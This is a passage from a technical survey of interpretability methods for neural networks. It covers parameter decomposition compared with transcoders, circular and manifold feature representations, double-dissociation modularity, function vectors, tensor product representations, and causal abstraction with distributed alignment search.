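Requiring complete robustness would be too strict, however. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add small amounts of interference that mostly cancel. An adversary could keep all the positive interference and remove all the negative, which would break a decomposition that most researchers would accept. Bushnaq and colleagues try to make the adversary look for flaws that affect many inputs. In their evaluation, it must use the same values r_c for every text in a batch. In training, it carries its values over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch.

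### The decomposition of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents. After the decomposition was trained, 9,972 were still in use, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical token, 205 subcomponents, about 2% of those in use, had an importance above 0.

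They measured how well the model predicted new text under different masks. The last column gives the share of the original model's training after which it had reached the same loss:

| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
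| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The third and fourth rows differ from the second, so the unimportant subcomponents do make a difference. The model does better with random amounts of them than with none. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token falls by about a fifth. The 205 subcomponents thus account for most of the model's predictions, but not for what it learned in the last 88% of its training.

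Bushnaq and colleagues also gave a language model several texts, all but one of which activated the same subcomponent, and tested whether it could pick out the odd one. Subcomponents did about as well as transcoder latents once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss. VPD gave a smaller increase for the same number of active parts, counted per matrix or per MLP layer, and for the same total number of active weights. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, which is what the test measures, while they had trained the transcoders to imitate each layer's output.

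They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output too, and VPD's clear advantage disappeared. When the transcoders received inputs from an unmodified run of the model, as in training, the best ones with 16 active latents raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. In a second test, each transcoder received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier ones. The loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 for transcoders trained on unmodified inputs. Transcoders trained with the errors and tested without them also failed, with increases of 1.6 to 2.2. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. The transcoders trained with the errors had apparently learned to compensate for one another, which lowers the loss even if they imitate the individual layers poorly.

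### How many parts, and whether they recur

If a method finds parts that are really in the network, giving it more capacity should not produce more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number that became active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with similar sparsity and accuracy. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

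The researchers also checked for splitting directly by comparing write directions between small and large versions. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, but only 2.7% of subcomponents did. The subcomponent figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because many subcomponents may have had no match at all. A match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and even two VPD runs of the same size, started from different random values, have an average best similarity of only 0.48.

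This average best similarity between runs is a common measure of consistency:

| Method | Trained to match | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, read directions | Final output | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | Final output | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | Final output | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
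| Cross-layer transcoder | Each layer's output | 0.61 |

The score for whole subcomponents is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, but it is still far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents. VPD is about as consistent as transcoders with the same kind of objective, and much less consistent than transcoders with their usual objective. The number of parts is stable across runs, but the parts themselves vary considerably. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and they care more about whether a decomposition reflects the model's computation than about whether it recurs across runs.

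### One attention pattern across several heads

VPD treats the query matrix of an attention layer as one matrix for all the heads. A subcomponent therefore has a single read direction, while its write vector has a segment for each head. The same is true of the keys. The attention score in head h, apart from a constant factor, is then a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent c and a key subcomponent d:

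s_ij^h = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c · x_i)(u_c^h · R u_d^h)(v_d · x_j)

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens and gives the model information about position. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so one pair can produce a similar attention pattern in several heads.

In the second attention layer, one of the six heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, which makes it a previous-token head by the usual standards. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues looked at the largest query subcomponent, number 316, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329, which are important at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Both have their largest segment in the previous-token head and substantial segments in others. In several heads, the middle factor for this pair is large when the tokens are close together and small or negative when they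 are far apart.

This suggested that the pair produces attention to recent tokens throughout the layer. To test this, the researchers ablated the layer's query subcomponents one at a time. Removing subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other had no visible effect. They also removed only the pair's term from the attention scores of individual prompts, and the heads stopped attending to recent tokens. This second test is more specific, because ablating subcomponent 316 also removes its interactions with other keys.

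One of these, key subcomponent 119, responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together with query subcomponent 316, it directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, such as the end of the last clause. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and one to boundaries much further back.

The heads share a rule for where to attend, but they do not seem to copy the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' output-value circuits read from the residual stream and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. Several heads may therefore attend to the previous token because one head could not copy all the necessary information from it. This evidence is weak because the differences from random matrices were small.

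The result also isn't a confirmed case of attention superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve that term for layers that perform more computations than they have heads, and the main previous-token head makes sense when studied alone. But anyone who studied only that head would miss that the same query-key pair controls attention in neighbouring heads.

Other pairs are more selective. Query subcomponent 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". One key subcomponent responds to "it" and another mainly to "there", so the pairs detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". The query subcomponent has a high value of v · x on most linking verbs, but it usually has little causal importance when the verb follows "she" or "they", because no matching key is present. The pairs sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

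### Editing the weights by hand

Because subcomponents are pieces of the weights, a researcher can change one directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in an MLP layer that respond to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write vector of one with a multiple of the direction that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

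They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers call their example cherry-picked because they looked for a behaviour with its own subcomponents. A manual edit could still be useful where labelled examples are scarce, or where someone needs to know what the edit does.

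### Robustness, simplicity and size

The adversarial test reveals the largest weakness. As the adversary gets more steps to search for harmful masks, the model's predictions move further from the original:

| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Within 160 steps, the adversary destroys the model's predictions by changing only subcomponents that are supposed to be unimportant. Some of this may be harmless interference that any adversary could exploit, but nobody knows how much. Bushnaq and colleagues think much better robustness is possible, and suggest judging a decomposition by whether it survives the removals researchers want to make. This standard is reasonable for an edit to emoticons, but it is a weak basis for combining thousands of explanations into one account of the model.

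The definition of a simple part is also debatable. Researchers want a short description of the computation, and they use low rank and low frequency as substitutes for it. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of that and no reason to think their choice is the best one. Their attribution graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what function neurons compute when they apply a nonlinearity to the sum of many subcomponents.

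The model is tiny by current standards, and the method takes a lot of compute even at this size. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, the network that predicts causal importance has over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This network also selects which 205 subcomponents to keep at each token, and the decomposition does not show how.

### Tying the weights to activations

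Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone cannot determine a decomposition, and that one should use activations to choose among the possibilities. Their method trains an SAE and a set of rank-one pieces together. Each piece is paired with one latent and is on only when that latent is active. The pieces must reproduce the output of the weight matrix rather than the output of the whole model, which makes training easier in deep networks.

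Cao and colleagues tested their method on one matrix from each of three models, the largest with eight billion parameters. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge picked the odd text out of five with an accuracy of 0.62 for their pieces and 0.20, or chance level, for VPD's. VPD's pieces were also active on many of the same tokens as each other. This is a bad result for VPD, but Bushnaq and colleagues developed and tuned VPD on all the matrices of a small model, while Cao and colleagues ran it on a single matrix of a much larger one.

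Cao and colleagues also dropped two of VPD's main requirements after finding that they had mixed or harmful effects. One was that the pieces add up to the original weights, and the other was that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Without these requirements, little prevents the pieces from imitating the matrix in a way the model does not use, which was the original objection to transcoders. Cao and colleagues treat transcoders as a special case of parameter decomposition.

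## Subspaces, modules and task vectors as larger units

SAE latents and the subcomponents of weight decomposition each write along a single direction. Units this small can separate things that a network uses together, so researchers have also looked for larger ones: subspaces with several dimensions, groups of neurons, and vectors that represent a whole task. Larger units shorten the description of a network but leave out what happens inside each unit.

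### Features that need several dimensions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, ask when several dimensions count as one feature. They call a feature *reducible* to smaller ones if its coordinates can be rotated, shifted and split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, the latitude and longitude of place names might be roughly independent, and a model that gives each breed of dog its own direction would have only one breed active at a time.

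Days of the week on a circle are harder to split. Number the days from 0 to 6 and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The coordinates are dependent, because the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. No direction can give the same value for most of the days, because a straight line crosses a circle at most twice.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The *separability index* is the least information that one part gives about the other under any rotation. The *mixture index* is the largest share of inputs that some direction, after a shift, maps almost to zero. For seven equally common days spaced evenly around a circle, the separability index is 1.95 bits, compared with 0 for independent parts, and the mixture index is only 2/7.

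Counting forward from a day also requires both coordinates. If a day is at angle α, moving forward by an angle β gives the new first coordinate

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which depends on both old ones. Earlier work had found this "clock" algorithm in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic.

To find such features in language models, Engels and colleagues started with SAEs. Two latents could cover the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE therefore tends to learn many latents around the circle, with neighbours pointing in similar directions. The researchers grouped latents by cosine similarity to find these sets, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results using PCA. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle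 in calendar order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open language model.

Activations can form a regular shape that the model does not use. Hanna and others, for example, found that numbers from 0 to 100 formed a U shape in a model's activations, but that the shape played no causal role. Engels and colleagues therefore tested whether models use the circles by altering them while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did arithmetic with days and months. They report that both models compute with the circles.

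Describing days of the week by their position in a plane ignores everything in the activation outside that plane, such as whether the text contained "Monday" or an abbreviation. *MAxBench* (2026) proposes two standards that help judge this loss. A representation of a concept is *complete* if one can extract everything relevant to the concept from it, and *exclusive* if one can extract nothing unrelated. A plane that is too small is incomplete, which one can detect by checking whether the rest of the activation still predicts the day.

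### Curved representations

A circle is one case of a *representation manifold*, the shape that activations trace as a concept varies continuously. According to *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), a concept whose values form an interval gives a curve, one whose values form a circle gives a loop, and one whose values form a rectangle gives a sheet. These shapes can bend through more dimensions than the concept has.

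According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found, for example, that three mid-sized language models place integers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, 6, 16 and 36 share a position, so this circle represents the last digit. Activation patching confirmed that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction.

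Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a similar curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) explains the bends as a compromise. A straight line would use only one dimension but make neighbouring counts hard to distinguish, while a separate dimension for every count would use too many. Many attention heads each contribute part of the curvature. The study also notes that discrete features can sometimes describe such a curve equally well, so finding a manifold does not make the latents along it wrong.

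Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to a symmetry in the training text: how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics take on this geometry, and their predictions also match large language models. The geometry persists even after they remove every sentence that mentions two months. A model may therefore have a circle of months because of this symmetry, whether or not it uses the circle to count, so interventions are still needed to test whether it does.

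Curvature also affects how best to intervene on activations. Suppose a researcher wants to move an activation from Monday to Thursday on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, where it does not clearly resemble any day. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that steering in smooth steps from one weekday's average activation to another's changes a model's behaviour. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) argues that purely linear representations of concepts are often inadequate, but its experiments cover only numerical settings. According to *MAxBench*, current methods for fitting manifolds apply only to concepts with ordered values, such as days and years, and not to concepts such as animals.

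### Three definitions of a module

A researcher can ask whether two whole functions of a network use separate parts, instead of looking for one concept at a time. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) borrows its standard of evidence from neuroscience, where the best evidence for separate functions is a *double dissociation*. In a double dissociation, damage to one region impairs the first function but spares the second, and damage to another region does the reverse.

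They multiply a layer's activation h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Q h = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

Block z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and z_rest contains everything else. Their three definitions of modularity differ in which matrices they allow:

- *Unit-level*: Q may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons.
- *Orthogonal*: Q may be any rotation, so each function needs its own subspace, at right angles to the other.
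- *Linear*: Q may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches space, so the subspaces may meet at other angles.

Every reordering counts as a rotation here, and every rotation is invertible, so a network that meets one definition also meets those after it. To score a division, Saha and colleagues ablate each block and compute a double dissociation index:

DDI = max( min(T_A, T_B) − max(U_A, U_B), 0 )

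T_A is the drop in accuracy on task A from ablating A's block, and U_A is the drop on task A from ablating B's block. Likewise, T_B is the drop on task B from ablating B's block, and U_B is the drop on task B from ablating A's block.

The two-neuron code for redness and roundness meets the second definition but not the first. Suppose it stores two values p and q, each +1 or −1, along the same directions as before, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Task A is to report p, task B is to report q, and the network guesses when a reading is zero.

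| Ablated part | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Second neuron | 75% | 75% |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | 50% | 100% |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | 100% | 50% |

Ablating either neuron harms both tasks equally, so the DDI is 0. After a rotation, each ablation reduces one task to guessing and leaves the other intact. The DDI is then 0.5, the highest possible score when guessing is right half the time.

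If the network instead stored p along (1, 0) and q along (0.6, 0.8), the directions would be 53 degrees apart and no rotation could separate them exactly. The matrix that maps activations (a₁, a₂) to (a₁ − 0.75a₂, 1.25a₂) recovers p and q. Its largest stretch is twice its smallest, and this ratio is called the *condition number*. Without a limit on this number, Q could magnify differences too small to affect the network.

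### Recurrent networks without specialised neurons

Saha and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. Each network had 256 neurons. In the "Anti" task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it indicates the stronger of two stimuli. The team trained Q so that a linear readout from each block could perform its task, then ablated one block at every time step on new trials.

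Yang and others found in 2019 that the choice of nonlinearity affects specialisation. With softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, 74% of the neurons varied mainly during one of these two tasks, compared with 30% with tanh, which levels off at both ends. Both functions act on each neuron separately and so give the layer a privileged basis, but only softplus led to clear specialisation.

| Division | DDI with softplus | DDI with tanh |
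|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ranked by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces from a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of neurons in the tanh network raised its score only to 0.08. The tanh network therefore keeps the two tasks largely separate, but not in separate neurons. With softplus, the linear map scored slightly lower than the rotation even though it allows more divisions, so training did not always find the best division.

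The method did not separate tasks that share a computation. DM1 reached at most 0.05 when paired with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, or with one in which the network must ignore some of its input. This is reassuring, because a method that separated every pair of tasks would reveal nothing about the network.

A second experiment used ten networks that judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Neither neurons nor rotations produced a dissociation, but linear maps did, and 15 dimensions per task were enough for a DDI of 0.28. The highest possible DDI here is about 0.37, because accuracy can fall only from 87% to the 50% expected from guessing. Random maps that stretched space by the same amounts scored below 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

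One direction may be too small a unit, as the same networks show. Using linear regression, the researchers found a direction that predicted motion strength well, with an R² of 0.77, and a similar one for colour. Ablating either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but ablating the whole motion subspace reduced accuracy on motion to 51% and left accuracy on colour at 84%.

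The two subspaces do not capture everything the network does. Ablating the remaining dimensions reduced accuracy on both tasks to 72%, so these dimensions hold information that the tasks share or that duplicates what is in the subspaces. Identifying a 15-dimensional subspace also does not show how the network weights the evidence inside it.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For image and language models, Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that share one property. They combined each of 800 photographs with the style of each of 800 paintings. Images of the same scene should be close together in the content subspace, and images in the same style close together in the style subspace. For language, they paired sentences with paraphrases and with sentences that had the same grammatical structure but different words.

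They then looked up each test input's nearest neighbours in each subspace. The ratios in the table show how many times more often the style subspace finds images of the same style than the content subspace does, and how many times more often the content subspace finds images with the same content than the style subspace does. The syntax and meaning scores are 0 if both subspaces retrieve the matching sentence equally often, and 1 if only the intended subspace retrieves it.

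| Division | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Syntax score, GPT-2 XL | Meaning score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Bounded linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other image networks gave results similar to those of Swin-Base, an image transformer. The exceptions were the ResNets, where style hardly separated under any map. Random labels produced ratios close to 1. The method failed, as it should, to separate an image's exact content from its category, because the content determines the category. The style subspace better predicted recorded brain activity in early visual areas, while the content subspace did so in areas that recognise objects.

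These results are weaker evidence than those for recurrent networks. The abstract describes the subspaces as dissociating "under subspace ablation", but the experiments on image and language models measured only retrieval, and the researchers list behavioural tests as a next step. Information can be present in a subspace that the model never uses. This is more likely here because some of the maps had condition numbers around 10,000, and such maps can magnify very faint signals. Paraphrases also share many words, so the meaning subspace may partly represent vocabulary.

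The zeros for GPT-2 XL are not strong evidence against neurons either. Saha and colleagues averaged a late layer's representation over all tokens. If this was the residual stream, there was little reason to expect its coordinates to specialise, because nothing acts on them separately.

All these tests require a researcher to name two functions in advance. The next step is to match subspaces to the variables of an explicit causal model.

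### Function vectors

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, and ends with "hot", the model tends to continue with "cold". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a *function vector*.

They build the vector in three steps. First, they run the model on many prompts for task t and average each head's output at the last token, which gives ā_h for head h. Next, they shuffle the answers in the examples so that the task is unclear, replace one head's output with its average, and record how much more probable the correct answer becomes:

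effect(h) = P(correct | shuffled, h set to ā_h) − P(correct | shuffled)

Finally, they average these effects over many tasks, choose the set H of heads with the largest ones, and add up the heads' average outputs for task t:

v_t = Σ_{h in H} ā_h

They used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. These 10 heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, though not all of them behave like induction heads on other text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats them as a separate mechanism from induction.

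Adding v_t to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model makes it perform the task without any examples. Averaged over six tasks, including translation and naming capitals, the accuracy was:

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
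| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Averaging the whole residual stream instead of selected heads raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. The vectors built from selected heads also work in ordinary sentences. Adding the vector for opposites raised how often GPT-J produced the opposite of x after 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' from 0.3% to 68%.

The vector only triggers the task. Adding it in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that later layers carry out the task. Todd and colleagues also found that a function vector often encodes likely answer words, but that this information alone is not enough to reconstruct the vector.

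A function vector leaves out what each head contributes, how prompts differ and how later layers produce the answer. The accuracy figures give an estimate of this loss. Todd and colleagues tested only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so its normal accuracy on them is 100%. When the vector replaces the examples, accuracy is 42.5 percentage points lower in GPT-J and 16.2 lower in Llama 2 70B.

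Methods for representing a task as a vector differ in which details they discard. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) contrasts function vectors with the *task vectors* of Hendel and others, which come directly from the residual stream and so do not identify any attention heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes a separate vector for each prompt to study what each example contributes. If a single prompt's vector works noticeably better or worse than the average vector, averaging has hidden an important difference between prompts.

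### Groups and communities of neurons

A group of neurons can also serve as a unit. Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons that were influential on the same prompts, and linked one group of six to words after "an". *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups neurons in image classifiers by what the neurons respond to.

One method collects the image patches that activate each neuron most. It then looks for the neurons in the previous layer whose removal would change this collection most, using integrated gradients to estimate their importance without testing every subset. Since a neuron may respond to several kinds of patch, the method divides each collection into clusters of similar patches and groups neurons that have similar clusters. This produces a tree of groups for each class, with weights for the connections between groups.

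Such a tree is much easier to read than a graph of single neurons. But it depends on the strongest activations, which can misrepresent a neuron, and it hides differences between members of a group. One could test whether these differences matter by ablating the members one at a time and treating the group as too coarse if the effects differ.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, look for groups in the weights instead. They trained small networks to move through grid worlds, gave each neuron a position, and penalised weights more if they connected distant neurons. During training, they also swapped neurons' positions to shorten the important connections. The networks developed separate modules for moving along different axes, but their performance fell moderately.

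To detect the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues adapted a *community detection* algorithm, which divides a network so that connections within groups are stronger than chance would produce. The standard version often split modules wrongly, partly because inputs connect to so many neurons. They therefore merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved a combined score. One part of the score checks whether the division of the weights agrees with a division based on which neurons are active together. The other is isolation:

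I = W_inside / (W_inside + W_crossing)

where W_inside and W_crossing are the total sizes of the weights within the module and across its boundary. If these are 18 and 2, then I is 0.9.

Treating a module as independent ignores the weights that cross between modules. These weights may matter more than their size suggests, and removing them to see whether the network still succeeds tests this directly. In a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, both modules used the key's identity even under the strongest penalty, because the network could not solve the task without it. Soligo and colleagues also changed a module's weights to confirm its function. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 32 neurons each and were trained to be modular, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary language models.

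### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

Physicists who simulate large molecules face a similar problem. They simplify a protein by keeping some of its atoms and ignoring the rest, and they need to know which choice loses the least information. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) applies one of the physicists' measures of this loss, *mapping entropy*, to neurons.

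They record only whether each neuron's activation is positive or negative, so every input produces a pattern of signs φ with some frequency p(φ). If they keep a subset of the neurons, patterns that differ only in the discarded neurons become indistinguishable. They spread the total frequency of these merged patterns evenly among them, which gives p̄(φ), and measure the difference from the original:

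S = Σ_φ p(φ) log( p(φ) / p̄(φ) )

The best subset of a given size is the one with the lowest S. Finding it requires neither labels nor gradients.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always have the same sign, positive half the time, and neuron 3 is independently positive 90% of the time. Keeping neurons 1 and 3 loses nothing, because neuron 2 is a copy of neuron 1. Keeping neurons 1 and 2 merges each pattern of frequency 0.45 with one of frequency 0.05, and splitting their total evenly gives each 0.25. S is then 0.53 bits, so the measure correctly favours keeping neuron 3.

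However, if neuron 3 were positive half the time, the merged patterns would be equally common and S would be 0, even though discarding neuron 3 loses a full bit of information about the pattern. A low mapping entropy therefore does not guarantee that the subset keeps all the information needed for the task. The measure also leaves out how strongly a neuron responds.

Mele and colleagues tested the method on networks with a known structure. They trained a student network to imitate a teacher with fewer neurons, so that several student neurons copied each teacher neuron. The method recovered the smallest set of neurons consistent with the teacher, and kept extra neurons when the copies were less exact. On a synthetic classification task and on handwritten digits, networks reduced to the selected neurons predicted better than those reduced to random subsets of the same size, most clearly when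 few neurons remained. This comparison tests whether the loss matters for the task, but random subsets are easy to beat.

### Roles and fillers

Adding up features does not record how they fit together. If a model represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. In 1990, Smolensky proposed solving this with the *tensor product representation*, which pairs each element, or *filler*, with a vector for its position, or *role*.

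McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, with Smolensky among them, tested whether ordinary networks learn this structure without anyone building it in. Their formula for a representation is

E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

where f_i is a filler's vector, r_i is its role's vector, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. W and b convert the resulting matrix into a vector of the right size.

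For example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and let the roles of subject and object be (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes a matrix with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). Swapping the animals swaps the columns, whereas adding the two animal vectors gives (4, 3) for both sentences. Multiplying the matrix by the subject's role vector returns the vector for the subject.

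To test a network, McCoy and colleagues train the vectors, W and b so that E matches the network's own representations as closely as possible. They then replace those representations with E and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right output. The replacement changed behaviour little or not at all in small networks of three types trained to manipulate lists, and in seven language models. They studied one of these language models, GPT-OSS-20b, in the most detail, using arithmetic, logic, code and language tasks.

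They also edited the representations. For example, when they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

A dictionary of single directions could represent the same sentences with a separate entry for each pair of word and role, such as "cats as subject". With 10,000 words and 10 roles, it would need 100,000 entries, compared with 10,010 filler and role vectors. It would also have no entry for a pair that was missing from the data used to build it. McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the formula still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the networks combine fillers and roles systematically.

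The formula replaces the entire process that produces a representation, so it describes the result but not how the layers compute it. It also discards any information that the chosen roles and fillers don't cover, such as the tone of a sentence. If the network then performs worse on a task, the missing information matters for that task, but a formula that is enough for one task may not be enough for another.

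## Matching a network to a higher-level causal model

A researcher who has a guess about the steps that produce a representation can write those steps as a short algorithm and test whether the network follows it. The units of this decomposition are the algorithm's variables, and the researcher has to find the part of the network that holds each one.

### Causal abstraction

A *causal model* is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For the sum of three numbers, one such model is

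S = a + b

Y = S + c

A neural network is a causal model with a variable for every neuron. *Causal abstraction* is a relation between two causal models in which interventions on the simpler one correctly predict the effects of corresponding interventions on the more detailed one. Geiger and others (2021, 2025) developed it for neural networks, building on general work on causal models by Rubenstein and others (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019).

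To compare the two models, one needs an *alignment*. It assigns each high-level variable a part of the network, along with a function that converts the activations of that part into a value of the variable. In the version that Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) use in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, the parts may not overlap, and some coordinates may belong to no variable. Let L be the network, H the high-level model and I an intervention on the network. The condition is then

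τ(result of L under I) = result of H under ω(I)

where τ converts the network's state into values of the high-level variables, and ω converts the intervention. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the simple model, and both routes must end in the same place.

This condition is stricter than requiring the network and the high-level model to give the same outputs. The calculations (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give the same answer for every input, but only the first has a variable for a + b. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed several closely related versions of the condition and do not agree on which to use when. It also defines a stricter version, in which each rule of the high-level model must match a particular set of the network's components.

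### Interchange interventions

Researchers don't know in advance which activations mean "S is 9", so they take them from a run on another input where S is 9. In an *interchange intervention*, they patch the activations of the part aligned with S from a run on this *source* input into a run on a *base* input. The algorithm predicts exactly what the network should then answer.

For example, the base could be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6. S is then 3 in the base and 9 in the source, and the right answers are 6 and 15. If the swap replaces S and leaves c at 3, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is wrong for both inputs.

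However, a single pair can mislead. Suppose the network really adds b and c first, and the researcher has swapped the part that holds b + c. The network then outputs 1 + 11, which is also 12. The source 4, 5, 7 distinguishes the two cases, because swapping a + b still gives 12, while swapping b + c gives 13.

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the same swap. This score should be compared with a baseline, because if the algorithm's answer to a yes-or-no question changes in only 20% of the pairs, a swap that has no effect on the network's answer scores 80%. Even a high IIA supports the alignment only for the pairs tested, as Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT*.

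### Distributed alignment search

The simplest alignments match a variable with a set of neurons, which fails if the code is distributed. Suppose one layer has computed S and c and stores them in two neurons, in the same way as the earlier code for redness and roundness:

h = ( (S + c)/√2 , (S − c)/√2 )

The next layer adds S and c. For the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6, the possible swaps give these results:

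| Part swapped | Activation afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.24, 0) | 6 |
| First neuron | (10.61, 0) | 15 |
| Second neuron | (4.24, 2.12) | 6 |
| Both neurons | (10.61, 2.12) | 15 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (8.49, 4.24) | 12 |

No set of neurons gives 12, so a search over neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no variable for a + b.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a subspace instead. It learns a matrix R whose k rows have length one and are at right angles to each other, and makes the swap

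h′ = h_base + RᵀR (h_source − h_base)

RᵀR projects onto the subspace spanned by the rows of R, so the formula replaces only the part of the base activation that lies in this subspace. In the example, k is 1 and R is (1, 1)/√2. The source and base differ by 6 along this direction, and the new activation encodes S = 9 and c = 3.

To find R, researchers start with a random R and make swaps for many pairs of inputs. They then adjust R by gradient descent to make the network's answers match the algorithm's, without changing the network's weights. They choose k themselves, though a variant called boundless DAS (Wu and others, 2023) also learns the size of the subspace.

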